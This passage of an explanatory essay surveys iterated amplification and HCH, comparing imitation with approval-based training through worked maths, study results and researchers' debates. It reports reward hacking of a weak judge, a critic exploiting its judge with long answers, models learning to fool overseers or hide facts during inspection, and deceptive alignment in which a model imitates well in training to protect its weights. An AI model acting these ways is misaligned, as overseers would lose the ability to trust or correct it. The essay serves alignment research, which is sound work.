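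Yudkowsky thinks that a tree of short-lived people could hardly do advanced work except by following rules they don't understand. He imagines people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. If they did it by following rules they don't understand, their good intentions would have no influence on how anyone used the method, just as good people operating a Turing machine don't make its program good.

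Christiano thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and he never claimed that a system with aligned parts must be aligned. His plan is to start with weak agents that have no harmful optimisation inside them, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. But in the exchange MIRI published, he agreed that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", which would put the project "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break hard thinking into parts, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

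How much each person gets to read also matters. If each person sees only a few words at a time, a message can't easily manipulate them, but Wei Dai doubts that such a tree could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs. If people can read whole documents, they can understand more of what they are doing, but a misleading argument or blackmail could corrupt one of them and then spread to others. Hubinger thinks people in the tree need to read more than a few words at a time, and is sceptical that the tree could achieve very much otherwise.

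Banning arbitrary programs in the instructions is not enough, because people also need to know what to do instead. Saunders describes a safety team that writes a manual on splitting questions and studies how workers behave after reading it. In a more extreme version, the team writes out rules for 100 million possible queries, and a lookup table replaces the workers. In both versions, the safety comes mostly from the team's preparation. An untrained worker's common sense can still catch a typo, but Saunders would find it hard to trust a large tree that relied on common sense alone. One reader replied that this gives up part of amplification's appeal, since researchers would again have to foresee the critical mistakes before building the system.

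### Safe at what level of ability?

Wei Dai pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if the people in it are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling HCH aligned means very little unless you also say what it can do. Hubinger accepted the point and restated the claim, saying that an HCH made of actual humans with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

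That claim is much weaker than it first appears. Hubinger prefers to talk about HCH for specific people rather than HCH at a given level of ability, because nobody knows what strange things the people might have to do to reach that level. But a developer starts with a task, such as the regional transport budget, and will be tempted to loosen the instructions until the tree can do it. An argument that the tree was safe under the old instructions doesn't show that it is safe under the new ones.

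### Crowds that behave unlike their members

Another of Hubinger's readers observed that human society is also made up of humans, and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes how this could happen in HCH. Someone deep in the tree ignores their subquestion and instead writes back with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive enough, each person above them passes it on.

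The ten-level tree in the previous section contains about 1.1 billion people. If one in a million writes a message like this, there will be about 1,100 such messages. The most persuasive ones are the most likely to reach the top, whether or not they are true. This is selection by score again, although nobody chose the score or intended to run a search. It is also the memetic selection that Hubinger hoped to exclude by controlling what the people do.

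Wei Dai is sceptical of HCH overall but thinks Wentworth relies too much on experience with real institutions. In standard economic models, most of the waste in organisations comes from members having different interests. Copies of one person would have the same interests, and the tree has unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that startups of about 20 people, who mostly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Part of the difficulty is working out whose contribution was useful, which people can't tell just from having good intentions.

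Both arguments rely on analogies with ordinary organisations, which are tiny compared with the tree. Shared interests would remove the motive to mislead, but the problem in Wentworth's example can arise without that motive, as long as people pass on what convinces them. Another participant suggested letting people in the tree run experiments, which could expose a false claim before it spread. That would help with a claim about bus ridership this month, but much less with a forecast for a transit system that takes ten years to build.

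### Is human-likeness worth wanting?

The argument so far has assumed that behaving like a human is a good sign. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, questioned this assumption in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. The talk drew on his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world that is worthless to humans.

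Carlsmith accepts that alien drives would be a disaster in an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can. He doesn't think anyone should build that kind of AI, and in the talk he was almost as uneasy about putting a human in the same position. Developers may also need to shut an AI down or change its values. People resist having such things done to them, and a faithful copy of a person could resist too.

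Carlsmith instead wants an AI that follows instructions safely, mainly because it rejects certain kinds of action, such as copying itself to another computer without permission. He compares this to an honest person who refuses to lie, rather than someone who tries to minimise the total number of lies in the world. An AI could have this disposition without thinking like a human. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, and many are still reliable enough to use. But Carlsmith thinks that less human-like motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, which is a good practical reason to prefer human-like ones.

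An audience member said that two people can agree about nearly everything in ordinary life and still disagree sharply once each searches very hard for the best possible option. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how an AI's behaviour will generalise. He hopes that rules about actions will hold up better than goals, because the AI uses rules to filter out options and has no reason to look for the most honest action imaginable. An AI that also pursues a long-term goal may still search for a way around the rules.

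For amplification, this suggests that human-likeness is useful mainly because it makes behaviour predictable, and that it is a poor substitute for limiting search. An overseer is familiar with people's ordinary answers and can guess how they might go wrong. It is harder to guess how the best of 10,000 answers might go wrong, even if a person wrote them all, because such an answer is less familiar.

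### Checking an imitation target

Before training a model to imitate an assisted human, a developer can ask:

1. What can the person use? If they can run code or call an optimiser, the model will learn to copy the results of that too.
2. How many candidates does the process compare in total? Multiply across rounds and helpers. Ten candidates per round come to 10,000 after four rounds.
3. Who decides when to search and how widely? The person deciding should know the scorer's weaknesses and have a rule for when to stop.
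4. Can someone explain why an answer is right? If each person can only say that they followed the manual, treat the tree as an unknown program and test it as one.
5. Can a subanswer change the subject? Record any message that tries to influence people beyond the one who asked, and check whether similar wording keeps reaching the top.
6. Which task is the safety claim about? Name it, and confirm that the tree can do it with the limits in place. If someone loosens a limit to make the task possible, start the list again.
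7. Do known flaws become more common with each round? Choose one that experts can spot, such as a missing cost, and count it in answers from the unaided person and then from every round of amplification. If the rate climbs while the scores improve, the process is selecting for the flaw, however closely *M* copies its target.

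## How to run amplification on the overseer's score

Approval-based amplification keeps the human, the helpers and the repeated rounds of the copying loop. In each round, *M* writes the answer and the human uses the helpers to judge it, instead of writing an answer for *M* to copy.

Christiano's usual version works by comparison. *M* writes two transit memos, say, and the human decides which is better after asking *M* subquestions such as which memo has the more realistic passenger forecast. A full round looks like this:

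1. Draw a question and have *M* write two or more answers.
2. Have the human compare the answers with *M*'s help.
3. Train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the human's verdicts.
4. Have *M* answer many more questions, score each answer with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers likelier.
5. Use the new *M* as the helper, and collect fresh verdicts on its answers.

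Like *H′* in the copying loop, the reward model reduces the amount of human time needed. It gives each answer a score, and the first answer's score minus the second's is its estimate of the log odds that the human would prefer the first. An answer can score well because it fools the human, but now also because the reward model is wrong about what the human would think.

*M* also has to learn to answer the subquestions. In Christiano's version, the human judges each subanswer as if its subquestion had been the top-level question. Training therefore doesn't reward a helper for swaying the main verdict.

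### The two updates side by side

Each training step changes the model's weights slightly. Here is one step under each scheme:

$$\text{copy:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log M_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad a \sim \mathrm{Amp}(M)$$

$$\text{score:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(S(q,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log M_\theta(y \mid q), \qquad y \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$$

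As before, *q* is the question, *a* is the assisted overseer's answer, *y* is the model's own answer and *S* is the score, which in practice usually comes from the reward model. The weights are θ, and *M*_θ(*a* | *q*) is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer *a*. The gradient ∇_θ log *M*_θ is the direction to move the weights to make an answer more likely, and η is the step size. The baseline *b* is the score that counts as neutral. The scoring update is called REINFORCE, and most reinforcement learning on language models uses a refinement of it.

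Both updates use the same gradient. The copying update always makes the answer more likely, because the assisted overseer wrote it. The scoring update makes the model's own answer more likely if its score is above the baseline, and less likely otherwise.

Suppose *M* writes four memos that score 6, 6, 8 and 9. One common baseline for each memo is the average score of the other three. The memo that scored 9 has a baseline of 6.67, so its weight is +2.33. The memo that scored 8 gets +1, and the two that scored 6 get −1.67 each. Without a baseline, all four weights would be positive, and the step would push towards the weak memos as well as the strong ones. Over many samples the weak memos would still become less likely, because probabilities have to add up to one, but the updates would be much noisier. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind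 of baseline and proves that it does not bias the update.

One reader asked Christiano why this method needs reinforcement learning, which is mostly for long sequences of actions, when each answer gets a single score. He replied that the model still has to write the answer one word at a time. The score comes only at the end, and the update above applies it equally to every word. If a memo wins because of one good paragraph, the update also makes the padding around that paragraph more likely.

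The scoring update can only strengthen answers that *M* writes. If all four memos are equally bad, every weight is zero and *M* learns nothing. William Saunders expected a model to learn faster by copying when people can give good examples, because it doesn't have to find them by chance. He expected it to learn faster from scores when the examples are poor or it can't reproduce them exactly. The obvious compromise is to copy first and train on scores afterwards.

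### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards scoring

Ought first tested whether people could complete a hard task by splitting it up, which it called *factored generation*. In March 2019 it switched to *factored evaluation*, in which people split up the job of judging an answer. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) gives the example of listing the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, participants only decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

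One reason was that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Ought also saw no point in using small human steps to rebuild an ability that an expert or model already has. If a model trained in the ordinary way can write a good transit memo, the overseer only needs to recognise one.

Another reason was that copying requires a way to measure how close a model's behaviour is to the demonstration. A demonstration shows the intended behaviour, but it doesn't rank the alternatives when a model can't match it exactly. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot that needs ten seconds to stack them may match the person best by knocking them over every time. A score can instead reward stacking slowly, which is the right behaviour even though the person never does it. Christiano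 called maximisation a sensible fallback and "the only one which we really understand at the moment", though he still thought it was worth trying to repair direct imitation.

He also expected this problem to get worse with amplification, because the assisted overseer keeps improving and will eventually do things that the model being trained can't copy. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and try another approach whenever the model stops learning.

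The last reason was practical, since any interesting task needed an enormous tree of human work under factored generation. Saunders thought evaluation would be easier to test on people, partly because experimenters can bring in experts who have seen all the material. In Ought's experiments, two experts read a whole music review, and one of them tried to mislead a judge who could read at most 650 characters of it. The judge could ask up to six questions, and further judges settled disputes about the answers. Nobody could lie about the review's exact wording.

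These trees also grew large. In one, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest. It had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In Ought's later *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (2020), splitting up the evaluation helped judges tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, while judges who didn't split it did no better than chance.

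So the case for scoring in 2019 rested more on the difficulties of copying than on any proof that people could score well.

### Summarising novels

OpenAI ran the first large test of scoring on a task that people find laborious. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a novel and another hour to write the summary.

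A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A labeller could judge a summary near the top of the tree by reading the model's summaries from the level below instead of the book, which made each judgement more than 50 times quicker. This was only part of the amplification loop, because the splitting rule was fixed and nobody distilled the whole tree into a model that could summarise a book in one step.

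Wu and colleagues first trained the model to copy human summaries, then trained it by reinforcement learning on labellers' comparisons. They ran both methods on short passages with a 6-billion-parameter model to see whether comparisons were worth collecting.

| Copying only | Copying, then scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
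| 20,000 written summaries | 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons | Scoring clearly better |

Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time. A comparison took about 1.8 minutes, because labellers compared several summaries of each passage. In the bottom row of the table, the written summaries therefore represent roughly 2,200 hours of human work and the comparisons 1,400, yet the comparisons gave the better model. Each comparison also carries less than one bit of information, while a written summary can carry thousands. This is good evidence that judging takes less human work than demonstrating, at least once copying has made the model decent.

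To test summaries of whole books, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The largest scoring model clearly beat the largest copying model, but it had trained on much more data, which may explain part of its lead. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but its average rating was still well below that of human summaries.

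Training higher up the tree was disappointing. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop or rule out a bug. They found that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were less coherent, so an overseer who depends on poor helpers gives a worse training signal.

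The overseer also couldn't detect some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Labellers higher up compared each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book, so they had no reason to object. If a helper's mistake looks plausible, the amplified overseer will reward answers that repeat it.

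Repeated scoring can also change a model's style. When Wu and colleagues started each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model, the model came to favour summaries beginning with a character's name and the word "reflects". They went back to starting every round from the most recent copying model.

### What the 2026 versions changed

In the book study, a program chose the subtasks. Gandhi and colleagues let the model choose them. Their model can start a new copy of itself, give it a subtask and use what it returns, and that copy can do the same. Reinforcement learning then trains every copy in the tree, with the reward

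$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } s \text{ over the subtasks that } X \text{ handed out}$$

where *s*(*X*) is between 0 and 1 and measures success on task *X*, and λ sets the size of the bonus for useful delegation. Taking an average stops the model from earning more simply by starting more copies. In a crafting game, a program can check whether each subtask succeeded. For questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, no program can check the subtasks, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges them.

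Judging every node takes a lot of resources, and a yes-or-no verdict gives little detail. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model also does the scoring. Before handing a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a rubric, a short list of weighted criteria for success. The rubric stays fixed so that nobody can adapt it to the copy's output. A separate call to the same model then scores the output against the rubric.

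On a set of text games that require coordination, the results depended heavily on the quality of the scoring. All four versions started from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| How training scores the subtasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| An outside judge's yes-or-no verdict, as in Gandhi and colleagues' method | 51.9% |
| The model's own rubrics, with no training in writing them | 51.1% |
| The model's own rubrics, after training in writing them | 60.3% |
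| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 65.1% |

To train the model to write rubrics, Lyu and colleagues ran the same subtask several times and had an outside judge label each attempt. They rewarded rubrics for ranking the successes above the failures. They didn't reward rubrics for the success of the main task, because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work, and the two could have changed together in ways that raised the scores without improving the answers. In the crafting game, they also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading the scores out, which needs no labels, but success fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

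In these games, both methods could always check the final answer, but an overseer of a transit plan cannot. Neither study collected human judgements, so neither updates Wu and colleagues' comparison of human time. Copying remains useful in the same setting. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) used supervised training to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to work inside a program that lets it call itself, and reports an average gain of 12.4 points over the original model.

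### Approval-maximisers between the humans

If the same model answers questions, helps the overseer and scores the answers, an outside check on the final answer can keep the model honest. Without that check, the overseer depends on help from a model that has learned to win approval. This is Hubinger's main objection to the approval-based scheme.

The newest model, *M*, maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model, *M′*. That model learned to maximise the approval of a human who consulted a still older model, *M″*, and so on down the tree. Even perfect training would not necessarily produce the answers HCH would approve of most, because the person giving the score gets information from approval-maximisers, each of which has learned to satisfy a different part of the tree. As a result, nobody can describe this tree's optimum the way they can describe HCH.

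Training on approval also rewards *M* for fooling the human. Hubinger worries that such a model would be more likely to hide facts during an inspection. If the inspection counts towards the score, the model might also learn to obscure its internal workings. But he acknowledges that the training could instead make the overseer a better inspector, because its helpers would have learned to be useful. Saunders believed that approval-based amplification could be safe at its optimum too. Wei Dai said that Saunders still needed to explain why it wouldn't fail.

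### How training amplifies a flaw

This matters even if the overseer is rarely wrong. Suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, *M* gives an exploit, an answer that takes advantage of a blind spot in the overseer. The overseer scores the exploit 1.0 and every other answer 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any flaw of this kind.

A simple model of training is the *exponentiated update*, which multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power of its score and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

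$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\, e^{\eta S(y)}$$

With a step size η of 1, each step multiplies the odds of the exploit by *e*^0.4, or about 1.49. Subtracting a baseline changes nothing, because it affects every answer equally and the rescaling removes it. After *t* steps the odds are

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \;=\; \frac{0.001}{0.999}\; e^{0.4t}$$

The odds are even when *t* = ln(999)/0.4, which is about 17.3, so the exploit becomes the likelier answer at step 18.

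| Step | Probability of the exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.603 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.621 |
| 15 | 29% | 0.715 |
| 18 | 57% | 0.829 |
| 25 | 96% | 0.983 |

The average score hardly moves for ten steps and then climbs quickly. To a developer who watches only the score, the model seems to have just learned the task. A model trained to copy the assisted human would stay at one exploit in 1,000, provided the human produces exploits that often by mistake and doesn't search for high scores.

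Making the exploit rarer helps surprisingly little. If it starts at one in a million, it still becomes more likely than not at step 35. Halving its advantage from 0.4 to 0.2 instead also moves that point to step 35. When fixing an overseer, reducing how much it overscores exploits is therefore at least as important as making them rarer.

Real training can be much slower than this at the start. REINFORCE can't reinforce an exploit until *M* writes it, which takes about ten steps on average with 100 samples per step. Even then, the updates toward the exploit are small while it is rare. If *M* were two adjustable numbers, one for the exploit and one for everything else, the average REINFORCE update with the same step size would take about 1,270 steps to bring the exploit to even odds. The exploit still comes to dominate eventually, unless something limits how far *M* can move from its starting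 point.

The next round could make the problem worse. If the same blind spot applies to subquestions, most of the helpers' answers are now exploits too, and the human has to use those answers to judge new memos.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a real model. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. They used the correct answers only to monitor the results. The judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6%. But the reward kept rising, so a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

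### Does the overseer have to be secure anyway?

Christiano replied that useful systems will search anyway, so the overseer has to be secure under either scheme. He therefore saw little to gain from avoiding reinforcement learning. His main hope was *security amplification*, which combines many overseers, each of whom can be fooled, into one that is harder to fool. He said it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human. Learning can add new weaknesses, and a model may be unable to represent a secure policy. Wei Dai added that splitting a task is a bit like programming, and people who do it will introduce bugs.

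Saunders agreed that the problem affects both schemes and suggested two possible solutions, though he had not demonstrated either. The overseer could put more effort into each answer as training goes on, to stay ahead of the exploits. Or it could reject every doubtful answer, though this would also throw away many good ones.

Even so, the two schemes may need very different amounts of security. When a person compares ten memos, a flaw in the scoring has ten chances to show up, while Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning ran for up to 200,000 summaries at a time.

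Debate and recursive reward modelling, which *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes as variants of iterated amplification, both try to give the overseer better help. In recursive reward modelling, the assisted human specifies a reward function and the next model trains on it, which suits tasks with many steps as well as tasks with a single answer. In debate, the model trains to win arguments in front of a judge. Christiano thinks the main advantage of debate is in choosing which subquestions to examine. Ordinary amplification might never reach a mistake deep in the tree of subquestions, but a debater that gains from exposing the mistake can direct the judge to it. Hubinger doubts that this is enough, because a false claim can be easier to argue for than a true one and nobody knows what perfect debating would look like.

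Kenton and colleagues tested a simple form of debate on the same mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another argued that it was wrong, and the weak judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. But in early runs the critic learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every time by writing at length. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake. Human judges may get more out of the arguments than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference in its title.

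## When the copy is imperfect

The arguments for copying mostly assume that the model can match the assisted human. A real model will lack some of the human's skills and will make mistakes even on tasks it has learned. Some of these failures are harmless and others are dangerous, and the copying objective doesn't reliably favour the harmless ones.

### The robot that fails every time

In the block-stacking example from *Against mimicry*, the person stacks the blocks in three seconds or, 5% of the time, knocks them over. The robot can fail just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, and the person is never that slow. Write *P* for the person's behaviour and *Q* for the robot's. The KL divergence from the robot to the person is

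$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

If the robot always knocks the blocks over, the sum has a single term, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, which is about 3 nats. If the robot stacks slowly even once in a million trials, one term has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. Minimizing the divergence therefore produces a robot that knocks the blocks over every time.

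The copying objective from the first section uses the opposite order, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which averages over what the person does. Here it is infinite for every robot, because none of them can stack in three seconds. Suppose instead that the robot manages a quick stack once in 10,000 trials. The divergence is now finite, and failing in all the other trials is still best, because slow stacking never matches anything the person does. But stacking slowly in 95% of trials is only 0.15 nats worse than failing in them, so a small bonus for finishing the job would reverse the ranking. No finite bonus would reverse it in the robot-first order. This difference matters in practice because self-distillation on the student's own text often uses the robot-first order.

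A language model can write any sentence the overseer can write, but it may not be able to do the work that produced it. If the overseer's transit memos give a ridership forecast worked out with ten helpers, a model that can't do the calculation will still learn to give a forecast. It will pick a number from the usual range and state it in the overseer's confident tone.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) documents something close to the block-stacking case in AI agents. The student learns to match a teacher's probabilities while it acts. Whenever it gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, the update lowers that probability, even if the action worked. In a student from the Qwen family, successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from an average probability of 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. Actions the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. At first the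 student gained more tasks than it lost, but after its peak it gained the equivalent of 85.7 tasks and lost 100.7. It usually kept a task if it had another way to do it, and lost the task if the disfavoured action was decisive.

### When the overseer outgrows the learner

The block-stacking result has a general form. Let *A* be the set of things the learner can do, and *P*(*A*) the share of the time the person does one of them. In the robot-first order, the closest copy is the person's own behaviour with everything outside *A* removed:

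$$Q^*(y) = \frac{P(y)}{P(A)} \;\text{ for } y \in A, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q^* \,\|\, P) = -\ln P(A)$$

For the robot, the only thing left in *A* that the person ever does is fail.

An assisted overseer who keeps improving will do more outside *A*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M* could have written 80% of the overseer's memos early in training, including the 1% that are careless. The closest copy is then careless in about one memo in 80. Later the overseer's memos are much better, and *M* could have written only 2% of them, still including the careless 1%. The closest copy is now careless half the time, although the overseer is no more careless than before.

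Christiano and colleagues designed their loop to keep this gap small. At each point the assisted human is only "modestly smarter" than *M*. The gap stays small only as long as *M* learns to match the assisted human, and a small model may be unable to learn everything its amplified version can do.

A large gap also makes training less stable. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses students that learn from their own text and often write answers to which the teacher assigns very low probability. Under certain conditions, the noise in their updates can be arbitrarily many times larger than in ordinary supervised learning.

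### Asking the overseer to simplify

Wei Dai's remedy is for the overseer to simplify, as a teacher would for a child, and it works well in the block example. If the person stacks slowly half the time, stacks quickly 45% of the time, and fails 5% of the time, the closest copy stacks slowly in 91% of trials. If the person always works slowly, the copy succeeds in 95% of trials.

The human has to know what *M* can manage, and must not simplify answers so far that they stop being useful. Hubinger points out that *M* could also lead the human to give oversimplified answers, by offering simpler and less useful help, because those answers would be easier for *M* to predict.

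In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on the wiki Arbital, Christiano proposed a more systematic way to find behaviour that both sides can manage. His method is a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that tries to tell Hugh and Arthur apart.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two attempts and guesses which is whose.
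3. Hugh changes his approach to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.
4. Arthur changes its approach to look more like Hugh. It has no other goal, and nobody describes the task to it.
5. They repeat this until one of the players is stuck.

At first, Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur with only a stopwatch, because only Hugh can stack the blocks in three seconds. Hugh can't imitate Arthur's failures, so the obvious way for him to confuse Eva is to slow down. Once Hugh takes ten seconds, Arthur can match him by stacking slowly, and would give himself away if he knocked the blocks over.

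Arthur learns the task from the game unless Eva can divide the successful methods into those Hugh can't use and those Arthur can't use. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Eva can always tell them apart, and Arthur never learns to cross the room in a way that Hugh would. Arthur can therefore learn only what both can do in the same way, which may be much less than either can do alone. Further amplification would have to make up the difference, and Christiano was less confident in this than in amplification based on approval.

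Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva identify him. He could learn this by trial and error if Eva gives detailed feedback, or more directly if Eva is a transparent model or explains its guesses.

Once Arthur is in use, playing every round with a human would take too much work, so the system normally just takes the action Arthur proposes. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects a mistake, it pauses for a check before acting. Hugh, who hasn't seen Arthur's proposal, questions Eva and works out an action of his own that Eva might mistake for Arthur's. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is Arthur's. Arthur wins a point if Eva is wrong and loses one if Eva is right. Arthur always chooses its action as if a check were about to happen.

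Nobody in this game selects actions for their results in the world, and if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can attribute that action to Arthur. This is an advantage over training on approval. But Arthur still learns to fool an evaluator, so training rewards it for resembling Hugh only in ways that Eva can detect. Experience with similar two-network training also suggests that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in ability, which is hard when one of them keeps improving.

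### Small errors over many calls

A model that can do everything the human does will still make some mistakes. In the locker example, finding the 64th power takes 64 lookups, and one wrong slip spoils the answer. If each lookup is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, all 64 are right only 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). The full tree's 63 splits can also go wrong.

| Reliability of each step | All 64 lookups right | All 64 lookups and 63 splits right |
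|---|---|---|
| 99% | 53% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 88% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 98.7% |

Distillation shortens the calculation but doesn't necessarily remove the errors. Each round combines two answers from the previous round, so if a model copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, its accuracy would be squared each round. It would fall from 99% on single lookups to 98%, 96%, 92%, 85%, 72%, and finally 53%.

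An imperfect copy can be right more often than its teacher. If the teacher's wrong answers are scattered over many lockers, the right answer is still the most common one, so a student that always gives the most common answer avoids those errors. This doesn't help with systematic errors, because if every copy of *M* misreads the same slip, the wrong number is the most common answer.

Voting has the same limitation. Taking the majority answer from three copies uses three times as much computation and reduces a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, so 64 such lookups would all be right 98% of the time. But if *M* gets a question wrong 60% of the time, voting raises its error rate to 65%. The improvement in the first case also depends on the copies making independent errors, which copies of one model often won't do.

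### Copying the teacher too closely

The model that supplies the training answers is an approximation. In the 2018 loop, *H′* only predicts what the human would do. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a student can get closer to such a teacher while getting further from whatever the teacher imitates, which the paper calls *teacher hacking*.

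In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model served as the truth. An 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student both learned a little from its answers, and the student then learned only from the teacher. On a summarisation task with 200,000 prompts, training for 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher answers produced teacher hacking, in which the student first moved closer to the truth and then away from it, while still getting closer to the teacher. This differs from ordinary overfitting because the student also got better at matching the teacher on prompts it had not trained on.

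The problem did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for every batch, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Spreading a fixed number of teacher answers over more prompts also helps, as does collecting two or three answers per prompt when the set of prompts is fixed.

Christiano and colleagues' loop lies somewhere in between, because it used each answer about ten times but kept adding new ones. Tiapkin and colleagues also kept their teacher fixed. In amplification, however, the student becomes part of the next teacher, so its errors carry over into the next target, along with random noise from sampling and training updates.

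### Yudkowsky's objection

Errors like these make a system less useful, and Yudkowsky thinks they also make it dangerous. In his MIRI critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he asks how quickly the safety of an exact copy disappears as the copy becomes less accurate.

Christiano thinks the safety of an imperfect copy depends on the kind of error. A copy that behaves exactly as he would with five fewer IQ points would still be fairly safe. A copy whose outputs are close to his by some numerical measure could lose the safety guarantee very quickly if something clever chooses where they differ. A copy that a human judge can't tell apart from a person offers no protection against anything the judge can't detect.

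The copying objective gives the weaker kind of closeness. Suppose *M* behaves exactly like the assisted human except that, with probability *p*, it does something the human would never do. The loss then exceeds its minimum by

$$-\ln(1-p) \approx p \;\text{ nats}$$

For one departure in a million answers, that is a millionth of a nat, far too little to notice during training. Over a billion answers, *M* would still depart from human behaviour about 1,000 times.

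Yudkowsky also thinks it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. It would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shuusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate them without pencil and paper. A developer who could make exact copies of people could therefore probably have built superhuman AI some time earlier.

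Yudkowsky put this more strongly in a later exchange with Hubinger, saying that accurate copies of a person that could do huge amounts of work would arrive many years after the world had ended. The imperfect copies available before then, he said, would kill people if used on that scale. A participant asked whether he meant that random copying errors would be enough, with nothing adversarial behind them, and Yudkowsky said that was close. He added that sufficiently strange work would eventually break even a faithful copy, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

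Hubinger agreed about the simple version of imitative amplification. If the only guarantee about a model is that it behaves like the person, he wouldn't consider it safe to amplify, and probably not even safe to train. It may have acquired a goal of its own that happened to produce similar behaviour during training.

Hubinger wants a model whose actual aim is to imitate the amplified person. He admits that most agents with that aim would be unsafe too, since they might seize more computers to imitate better. His solution is to define the aim in terms of the model's outputs rather than the state of the world. An output that seizes computers is a bad imitation, so producing it would not serve a model whose only aim is to make its current output match. The model must also keep the same concept of its output, whatever else it learns. Hubinger thinks fairly simple agents of this kind exist, though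 he lists further problems to solve. He treats how to train one as a separate problem, which may be harder for someone who has to run the scheme.

### The case that imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter dispute that training would produce a dangerous lookalike. In a 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, they answer six arguments for expecting imitation learners to cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve some part of the network taking over the rest for its own purposes.

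The story closest to Hubinger's worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which the network contains an agent with its own aims. The agent knows that it is in training, so it produces good imitations to protect its weights from change, then pursues its aims after deployment. Cohen and Hutter make two main objections.

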